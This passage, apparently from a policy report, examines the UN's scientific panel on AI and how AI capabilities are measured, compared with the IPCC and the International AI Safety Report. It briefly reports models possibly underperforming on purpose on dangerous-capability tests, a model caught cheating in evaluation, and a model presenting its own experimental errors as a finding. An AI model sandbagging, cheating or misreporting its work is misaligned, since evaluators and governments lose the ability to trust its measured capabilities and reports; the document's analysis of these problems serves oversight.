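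The UN called for candidates in September 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and António Guterres sent the Assembly a list of 40. The United States asked for a vote, although such appointments often pass without one.

The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The Republic, an American newspaper, reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's close links to Russian state institutions.

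The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, so she seems to object to what its reports might lead to.

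It is unclear why the United States waited until the appointments to object. Six months earlier it had let the resolution pass without a vote, although it forced one that same day on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. Its delegate objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which might mean that a different membership or mandate would be acceptable, but the charge of overreach suggests a broader objection.

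American scientists hold two of the Panel's 40 seats, the most any country may have, as do Chinese and German scientists. But members serve in a personal capacity, so their agreement does not commit their governments. Other delegations therefore cannot assume that the US government will accept the Panel's report as a technical baseline.

### Relevant to policy without prescribing it

The ban on prescriptions is harder to obey than it looks, partly because many governments want advice. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records the co-chairs' first briefing to the Assembly, in June 2026. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked whether the coming report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". The European Union asked how the Panel would, without overstepping its mandate, tell governments that its findings clearly called for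 action.

The Panel sometimes exceeds the limit. Its July report calls a move from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems "the most urgent governance shift required". That is a policy prescription, and a government that prefers to moderate content could fairly object. The report also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists, which is unlikely to reassure the US government.

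Conditional findings would give governments much of what they need. The IPCC can say how quickly emissions must fall to keep warming below a given temperature, and leave the choice of temperature to governments. An AI panel could say how much a particular safeguard reduces the success rate of a particular kind of attack, and what it costs to run. Governments would then decide how much protection to pay for.

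### Three other mandates

The UN Panel's task is one of several that governments could have chosen.

| Body | Who chooses the questions | Subject | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Its 40 members | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Prescribe policy or go beyond existing research |
| IPCC | Governments, with advice from scientists | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | Take sides on policy or do its own research |
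| Montreal Protocol technology panel | Treaty parties, at their yearly meetings | Substitutes for controlled chemicals, costs and requests for exemptions | Recommend policy |
| Safety Report | Its chair and authors, within a remit that governments backed at Bletchley | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them | Recommend policy |

The IPCC's mandate is the most similar, since it also assesses a whole field from published work and stays neutral on policy. The main difference is that governments approve the outline of each IPCC report, so they know in advance that it will address their concerns. The UN Panel's members chose their own topics and formed seven working groups, which cover subjects from the science of AI to children's safety. One group covers both security and environmental effects, and the chapter on the two takes up less than three pages of the July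 report.

The Montreal Protocol's technology and economics panel receives much narrower questions. The parties might ask how much money the treaty's fund will need over the next three years, or whether a country that wants an exemption for a banned chemical has no substitute. The answers are easy to use because the parties already know which decision they have to make. But parties ask only about problems they have noticed. A comparable question for AI would be which models released in the past year can complete a month-long software task unaided, and how often they succeed. The General Assembly could ask the UN Panel a question like this, since the Panel has said that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", but the Panel could answer only if somebody had already run the test.

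The Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where governments backed a scientific report on advanced AI. Britain, the host, asked Bengio to lead it. Its remit is general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. The second full edition appeared in February 2026. It has 220 pages, 1,451 references and more than 100 expert authors, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by a British research institute. More than 30 countries nominated members of the report's advisory panel.

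The Safety Report is the better reference for a negotiation about frontier AI because it covers the relevant risks in much more depth. It has much less on farming, schools or small languages, which matter more to many of the governments that voted for the UN Panel. The Panel has to cover these subjects too if it is to keep their support.

The two reports are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN Panel repeatedly cites the Safety Report, including for the point that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. A diplomat who finds the same claim in both should check whether it comes from a single source.

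### No tests of its own

The UN Panel's task is to review existing research, so it cannot run or commission tests of AI models and has to rely on what other people chose to measure and publish. Its finding on how fast AI agents are improving at software tasks comes from one study. The July report's account of AI and cyberattacks relies heavily on documents from the developer Anthropic and from Mozilla, which used Anthropic's model to find flaws in its Firefox browser. The report warns that developers largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share.

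A similar limit would have severely hampered the work on nuclear testing. In 1958 the research on contained underground nuclear explosions consisted of a single test. The Group of Scientific Experts later made progress because governments let it organise worldwide trials and learn from them. Even the broad proposal of February 2025 would not have given the UN Panel that power, because the research it mentioned was about gaps in countries' capacity, not how models behave.

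There are still good reasons for the limit. The members have other jobs, and they had less than five months between their appointment and their first report. Testing a frontier model takes specialist staff, computing power and the developer's cooperation. A panel without a budget would have to ask developers for most of this, which would make it more dependent on them. It would also have to defend its own test results while judging everyone else's. Governments that disliked a result could then accuse the panel of bias, much as the Soviet and American teams accused each other in 1959. The IPCC has also worked for decades without doing its own research.

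The limit may also be less strict than it sounds, because the resolution does not define "existing research". The Panel already cites company reports and papers that have not been peer reviewed. If a national AI safety institute tests a model and publishes the result, the Panel can assess that result the following week. Governments that want a particular measurement can therefore pay an institute to make it.

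The July report lists seven areas in which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on jobs and the misuse of biology by non-state groups. No government, institute or company is required to respond to that list. Governments could fix this without reopening the resolution, for example by agreeing that their institutes will divide up the gaps and report back before the next Global Dialogue.

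### The military exclusion

The resolution's preamble limits the Panel and the Global Dialogue to "the non-military domain". According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, this limit first appeared in the draft of 24 June 2025, two months before the Assembly adopted the text.

The exclusion clearly covers autonomous weapons. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also applied it to the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military. The panel may still address misuse by non-state groups, such as terrorists. On that subject, the July report finds that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

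This division depends on who uses a model, even when the model is the same. A study of whether AI helps untrained people with dangerous biology is mainly evidence about terrorists and lone attackers. A study of whether it speeds up trained scientists in a well-equipped laboratory is also evidence about state weapons programmes, and the Panel might have to leave that part out. Yet the Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme, and the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons are agreements between states. Negotiators who want to know whether AI makes a secret state programme easier to run or harder to detect will not find the answer in the Panel's reports.

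The Panel has not drawn the same line for cyberattacks. Its July report describes how an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Such flaws are as useful to armies and intelligence services as they are to criminals. A government that wanted to stop the Panel from covering cyber capabilities could cite the preamble and the Panel's own treatment of chemical and biological risk.

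The exclusion also covers human involvement in military decisions, a subject on which the two leading AI powers have made some progress. The Panel therefore cannot assess how a rule on this would work in practice.

The best argument for the exclusion is that it made the Panel easier for governments to accept. Those with advanced armed forces were unlikely to welcome 40 outside experts examining their military systems, and the resolution might well not have passed by consensus if the mandate had covered such systems. Much of the evidence is also secret, so the experts would have had to rely on what governments told them. The narrow mandate of the Group of Scientific Experts suggests that governments join more readily when the most sensitive questions are excluded.

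Military AI also has its own forums. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that talks on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025 and that the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026, but that many of these conversations are still exploratory. These are meetings of governments, and an expert panel would have to supply their technical baseline.

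Negotiators can turn to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board on chemical weapons, but the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not create a comparable body. The Safety Report covers both kinds of weapon and is not bound by the Assembly's resolution, so it can fill part of the gap. But it has no formal link to either treaty, and neither treaty's members have agreed to use it as their baseline.

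## Measuring AI capabilities when the strongest models are not public

The UN Panel runs no tests, so it must build its technical baseline from results that others publish. Most of these come from AI developers, a few government institutes, and small research organisations such as METR and Epoch AI. Their methods work well for comparing public models on tasks that a computer can grade, but less well for tasks that need judgement. Outsiders can rarely use these methods on unreleased models.

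### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, so a two-hour time horizon refers to two hours of human work, not to how long the system runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

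METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark automatically. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. If a task takes a person time *t*, the probability *p* that the agent completes it is

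*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

The 50% time horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The number *β* describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's results for several models, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
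| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by less than half. The relevant figure depends on what the negotiators are discussing. A ministry that wants to hand work to an AI agent needs a high success rate, but an attacker who can try a hundred times may need only a low one. The 80% horizon would therefore make cyberattacks look further off than they are.

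The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is very wide, probably because METR was running out of hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by this measure OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months.

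METR previously estimated slower growth in time horizons. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months, possibly falling to four in 2024. The UN Panel's range of four to seven months probably comes from these figures.

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a treaty applied to systems with a time horizon above 40 hours, an error of that size could mean that a system measured at exactly 40 hours really had a horizon of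 17 hours or 92.

A steady doubling time can hide large differences in how much AI systems have improved, because some doublings in task length are harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a developer than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

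METR's tasks also leave out most of what people do at work. They come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular workplace, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. The November update included some work that needs judgement, and the models did worse on it. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

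Both AI panels depend heavily on this one measure. The UN Panel uses it for its main finding on AI agents, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the Safety Report. If METR's human timings had a serious flaw, it would affect both reports.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes a different approach and combines the results of many *benchmarks*, or standard tests, in one index. Simple averages would be misleading because no model has taken every test and researchers keep replacing easy tests with harder ones. Epoch therefore uses a method similar to one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and the expected score is

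score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores together. Models that took both an old test and a new one provide the link between the two, so a new model can get a place on the scale without taking the old tests.

The scale has no natural unit, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. An overall score can also hide large differences between domains. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but its 164 on software engineering was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

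The scores also change after publication. Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 points in Lee's article but 166 in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October by Mantell and Stewart (2026), probably because each new result slightly alters the estimates for every model. A diplomatic text that cites the index would have to give the calculation date as well as the score.

### Two models tied on the index

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, and the results look quite different from the index. In the first round, in October 2026, researchers gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and drafting a short article. They marked the models' work by hand against the criteria they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average.

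Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An automatic test of whether the code ran would have missed the mistake.

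In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the index, but on the staff tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

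The 17-point gap is imprecise because Epoch's collection of tasks is small and its editors have their own views on what makes a good chart. Still, anyone who knew only the index would have expected no gap.

A third comparison from the same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, law and cybersecurity, but found it bad at software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues left out industries such as government and real estate because they wanted to measure the fields where they think the best models will matter most. A panel that serves agriculture ministries would choose other tasks and might get a different ranking.

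For these reasons a baseline should probably be a table, with separate rows for cyberattacks, biology, software, research, and work in the main languages, each with its own test, date and margin of error. Diplomats negotiate over particular risks and can learn little about any of these from a general score, although a single score would be easier for them to quote.

### Worn-out tests and models that recognise them

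Once the best models approach full marks on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives several examples in its July report. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On a set of PhD-level science questions, it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%.

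OpenAI's latest results are even closer to the maximum scores. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. The ExploitBench result is the most awkward for negotiators, because a perfect score shows that the model can do everything on the test but not how much more it could do against a real target.

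Some benchmarks were poor from the start. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight, verified only one, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information to decide on the other four.

Models may also have seen the answers in training, in which case a high score shows only that they remember them. To prevent this, researchers increasingly keep their questions secret. METR, for example, runs its private tasks only through suppliers that agree to keep no record of them. Secrecy makes the results more meaningful but harder for a foreign government to check, since its experts cannot see the questions.

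A newer problem is that models may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The UN Panel warns that a model could deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous capabilities, either on its own or because people instructed it to. Treaty negotiators should worry about both. A developer or government that wanted a model to appear to be below an agreed limit could train it to fail the relevant test. In 1959, the theory of decoupling raised a similar fear about nuclear tests.

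Evaluators can check whether a model is holding back on tests by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. METR did this before the release of GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that an automated review of the model's reasoning helped show that it was probably not holding back, and also caught it cheating many times. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. An outsider without the developer's help could have done much less.

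This method will become weaker as models learn to do more without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which the model had to answer without written reasoning. The researchers estimated that its 50% time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. The researchers had earlier expected models to take until the end of the decade to reach about 30 minutes.

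The comparison with METR's result also shows how much test conditions matter. The same model has a time horizon of about a working week on software tasks when it can use tools and written reasoning, and perhaps half an hour when it can't.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these measurements are easiest to make on public models, but developers do not release everything they build. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it kept a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.2, for vetted groups. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk limits. Published tests are therefore least likely to cover the models that matter most in a negotiation about dangerous capabilities.

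Outsiders sometimes learn about an unreleased model from something it has achieved. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes how a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved an 18-year-old conjecture in quantum computing by the third day of its run. The proof shows that the model can do at least one very difficult thing, but not how often it succeeds or where it fails, so a panel could do little more than record the result.

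METR's published record also has gaps. METR publishes a time horizon only after a model becomes public, even if it finished the measurement earlier. It does not promise to cover every release, and its time-horizon page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had no result.

Panels can instead test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Any competent laboratory can do this without permission, and the developer cannot withdraw the models. The results also give a rough idea of what closed models could do some time ago. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight model scores about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. At METR's latest doubling time, a lag of six and a half months would mean that the closed models' time horizon is about 3.5 times as long as the open-weight model's,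 although the lag and the doubling time come from different tests. The comparison covers only closed models that Epoch could score, so models that developers keep entirely to themselves may be further ahead.

### What testers see and what they may publish

Several arrangements give outsiders some view of unreleased models, but the testers with the most access are generally also the most restricted in what they can share.

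Developers' documents are the easiest to obtain. A system card describes the tests a company ran on a model, and in a risk report the company argues that the remaining danger is acceptable. Both can contain results that nobody else could produce, but the company chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish.

An outside review can correct some of this. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was only a low risk that misaligned models (models whose aims differ from what their developers intended) would cause catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The public version leaves out examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence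 suggested. Other experts know these examples exist but cannot judge them.

In its next investigation, of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR saw more but could publish even less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, say which findings depended on the missing evidence, and list the important items it could not discuss. The removal is more serious because much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations, and other experts might have read it differently.

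People who saw only the public material could not determine whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI. In November, Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version of METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the full report. Any international limit on AI systems that speed up AI research would depend on measuring this kind of acceleration.

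This kind of access requires the company's consent. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and computing credits, and names no Chinese developer. Commercial testers sometimes get early access too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, tested Claude Fable 5 before its public release in June. The firm's results help customers choose a model, but a ranking based on office work provides little information about catastrophic risk.

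The UK AI Security Institute can keep secrets more easily than a private group because it is part of a government. It has tested models from the leading American developers before release, and in late 2024 it published joint results with its American counterpart on one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. These arrangements are voluntary, so the institute depends on the companies' cooperation. Foreign governments also have to trust British officials to report unwelcome results about those companies.

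Joint tests reduce that problem because institutes that test the same model can compare their results and trace any disagreement to differences in method. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its joint tests are the closest thing in AI to the worldwide trials of the Group of Scientific Experts. But the first one used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could already download, and China was not a founding member. Joint testing has so far done more to improve methods than to reveal what unreleased models can do.

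The US government may now know more about the strongest unreleased models than anyone else outside the companies developing them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. Other governments therefore cannot tell which models American officials have tested, how they tested them or what they found. If American negotiators cited such results, their counterparts would be in the same position as the Soviet delegation in January 1959, when the Americans announced new data from nuclear tests in Nevada.

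### The case for secrecy

Companies and governments have good reasons to withhold some of this evidence. Anthropic described its cuts to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts clearly serve the company's commercial interest, but they may also serve the public interest, because details of how one company speeds up its research would help every competitor move faster, including less careful ones.

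The security argument is at least as strong. A full account of which attacks a model can carry out would help criminals decide where to use it, and a list of gaps in a company's monitoring would show them how to avoid detection. Each additional tester also creates another way the model could be stolen. The US government, which has accused Chinese firms of copying American models, is unlikely to let a large international panel access new ones directly.

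These arguments justify withholding training methods, attack instructions and unfixed weaknesses. They are weaker reasons to withhold a model's success rate on an agreed test and the date and conditions of that test, which are most of what a baseline needs. Even the success rate may be sensitive for the most dangerous capabilities, but testers could then report a range or say whether the model passed an agreed level.

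Secrecy also gives a company influence over what outsiders conclude, since the company decides which facts are confidential. METR's terms with Anthropic limited this influence somewhat. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose the removal and to say whether the findings depended on the missing information. A panel that cites confidential tests could insist on the same right, so that its readers at least know which findings they have to take on trust.

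### Countries that cannot check the results

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. The hardware is also concentrated in a few countries. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had the remaining 10%.

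This makes even an accurate baseline hard to trust. A government with its own institute can rerun a test that looks wrong, but one without an institute has to decide whom to believe, mainly among companies that sell the systems and two governments that compete over them. It may then judge a finding by who produced it. The Group of Scientific Experts had an advantage because dozens of countries ran their own seismic stations and could compare others' readings with their own.

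Many governments also have reason to doubt that the results apply to them. The UN Panel reports that researchers have built most tests around a few languages, and that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. A safeguard that works well in an English-language test may fail in Amharic or Khmer. If nobody has tested it in those languages and the baseline doesn't say so, readers may assume that the English result holds everywhere.

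Countries can check some of the evidence without building frontier models. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, and the UN Panel suggests national and regional safety institutes as one way to build the necessary skills. A regional institute could begin by repeating a published test on an open-weight model. If it got the same result as METR or the British institute, it would have some reason to trust their methods, although it would still have to rely on their reports about the models it could not test.

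## How a panel reaches agreement and records dissent

A test result enters the technical baseline only after a panel has agreed on a sentence about it. The members have to choose between "can" and "may" and decide which caveats to keep and how to handle colleagues who object. The IPCC gives governments final approval of its summaries, the UN Panel leaves the wording to its 40 members, and the Safety Report leaves it to a chair and a team of writers. Government approval probably makes findings somewhat harder to disown, but in climate policy it has not stopped a government determined to reject them.

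### How governments approve an IPCC summary

In *line-by-line approval*, government delegates must accept each sentence of a summary before the panel publishes it. Governments have been involved for years by then. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a paper for the designers of a panel on drug-resistant infections, Hughes describes how governments commission each IPCC report, elect the scientists who lead it, nominate authors and approve the outline. The authors then assess published research, and two scientists lead each chapter, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Outside experts review the first draft, and governments join them in reviewing the second. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received 78,007 comments.

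The authors also write a short summary for policymakers, and delegates meet with them for a week or two to approve it. The chair puts a sentence on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether the new wording still fits the chapters. Small groups work on the most disputed sentences in side rooms. Decisions need consensus, so one persistent delegation can hold up a sentence. If consensus fails, the rules let governments explain their differing views and have them recorded on request.

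Delegates cannot edit the chapters. They "accept" the full report, which means they agree that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, even though they have not discussed every line. The authors can refuse any change to the summary that contradicts a chapter, so delegates can soften or delete a finding in the summary but cannot reverse it.

Participation is very uneven. All 195 member governments of the IPCC formally own the text, but Hughes reports that roughly 120 attend its plenary meetings and about 40, a fifth of the total, take an active part in approving documents. Sessions often overrun, and delegates from poorer countries, whose travel a trust fund pays for, have had to leave before the end.

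### What approval sessions change

In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared drafts with final texts. Government review and approval made recent summaries 17 to 53% longer. In the one summary they followed through every stage, most changes came before the approval session, when its authors responded to written comments. These changes mainly improved clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes during the session focused more on policy relevance, extra examples and nuances of expert judgement. The finished summaries were about as readable as other professionally edited ones. Some of the researchers had helped to run IPCC assessments, so they had a stake in the result, though others can check their word counts.

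Passages shrank, however, when the subject was politically sensitive and delegates could not agree. The best-known cases come from the 2014 session in Berlin on cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014), that delegates had removed almost 75% of the summary's section on that subject and would accept only text that made no government uncomfortable. At the same session, delegates deleted figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Several developing countries feared the grouping would affect who had to make cuts under the Paris Agreement, then under negotiation. The figures stayed in a longer technical summary, which fewer diplomats read.

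The average growth in length therefore gives too favourable a picture. Delegates mostly add caveats and examples, but they tend to cut findings that would help decide who has to act. Comparisons between countries would be an obvious target for cuts in an AI report. The American and Chinese delegations would both have had reason to question the UN Panel's figures on their shares of computing power, and either could have blocked them.

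Until 1995, environmental and business groups could also speak during line-by-line approval. Hughes writes that the IPCC restricted this after a session that year at which the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, appeared to be working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations to slow progress.

### Broad consensus in the UN Panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no approval session. Its members met for the first time in March 2026 and finished their report by July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The Panel calls the result "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement". The word "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

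The mistaken word "unilateral" comes from an almost identical disclaimer in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of an earlier expert group, the UN's AI Advisory Body. That group claimed only a "majority consensus", so the Panel's "broad" suggests wider agreement. The Panel does not say how many members objected, or to what.

At the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa made the stronger claim that the report is "the minimum we all agree on", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations press briefing. That is hard to reconcile with a disclaimer that lets any member reject any point, and a diplomat should rely on the disclaimer. Ressa also said that 40 scientists who have to agree build "toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

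Scientists produce this kind of caution even without governments, which critics usually blame for it. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists have tended to understate coming changes because people in their profession value restraint and distrust drama. A panel that excludes governments avoids their vetoes but may still publish findings milder than what many of its members believe.

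The disclaimer lets a member who dislikes a couple of paragraphs sign the report instead of resigning, but it also makes the report easier to disown. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the Panel's two American and two Chinese scientists agreed with the findings on loss of control or merely let them pass. A government that dislikes a finding can therefore suggest that the experts were divided on it, and nothing in the report can disprove this.

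### The chair of the Safety Report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition of the Safety Report. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides the scope, picks the writers and has the final say on content, including the wording. An advisory panel, with members nominated by governments and international bodies, comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, and those who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

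These rules were due for review before later editions. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025, still offers the option of noting dissent. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a more collective arrangement. The chair has "ultimate responsibility", but the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content under the chair's leadership. The advisory panel gave "technical feedback only". According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent even the chair's views.

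The advisory panel for the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States, and from the European Union, the OECD and the UN. According to the UK government's page on the panel, members should share and promote the findings in their own countries. This arrangement gives governments a small stake in the report but no veto over it.

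A chair can settle a dispute quickly, and readers know whom to hold responsible. But the report's credibility then depends heavily on one person's reputation. Bengio is well known for warning about catastrophic risks from AI, so a government that thinks those risks are exaggerated has an easy reason to discount the report. The report's senior advisers do hold a wide range of views, and include Geoffrey Hinton, who shares many of Bengio's fears, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of such forecasts.

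| | IPCC summary | UN Panel report | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Scientists whom governments and others nominate | The 40 members, with drafting help from UN staff | More than 30 writers under the chair |
| Who comments on drafts | Outside experts and governments | The members; wider consultation is to follow the July report | Outside experts, government nominees, companies and civil society |
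| Who settles the wording | Governments by consensus, with the authors in the room | The members | The chair and the writers |
| How it treats dissent | Records it on request | Covers it with a general disclaimer | Allows a footnote or appendix, under the 2024 rules |

### Whether approval makes findings harder to disown

Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that a government cannot easily reject a finding its own delegate accepted. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit the procedure with securing political support from all 195 IPCC members. They also say that it slows the work, brings political bargaining into a scientific text, and may soften the summary.

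Bengio took the other side at the July briefing, arguing that facts and preferences are different kinds of things and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example and said that people who had seen it advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. António Guterres nevertheless claimed the benefit that approval is supposed to bring. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said at the launch, according to UN News (2026). Governments now have the report, but none has agreed that it is right.

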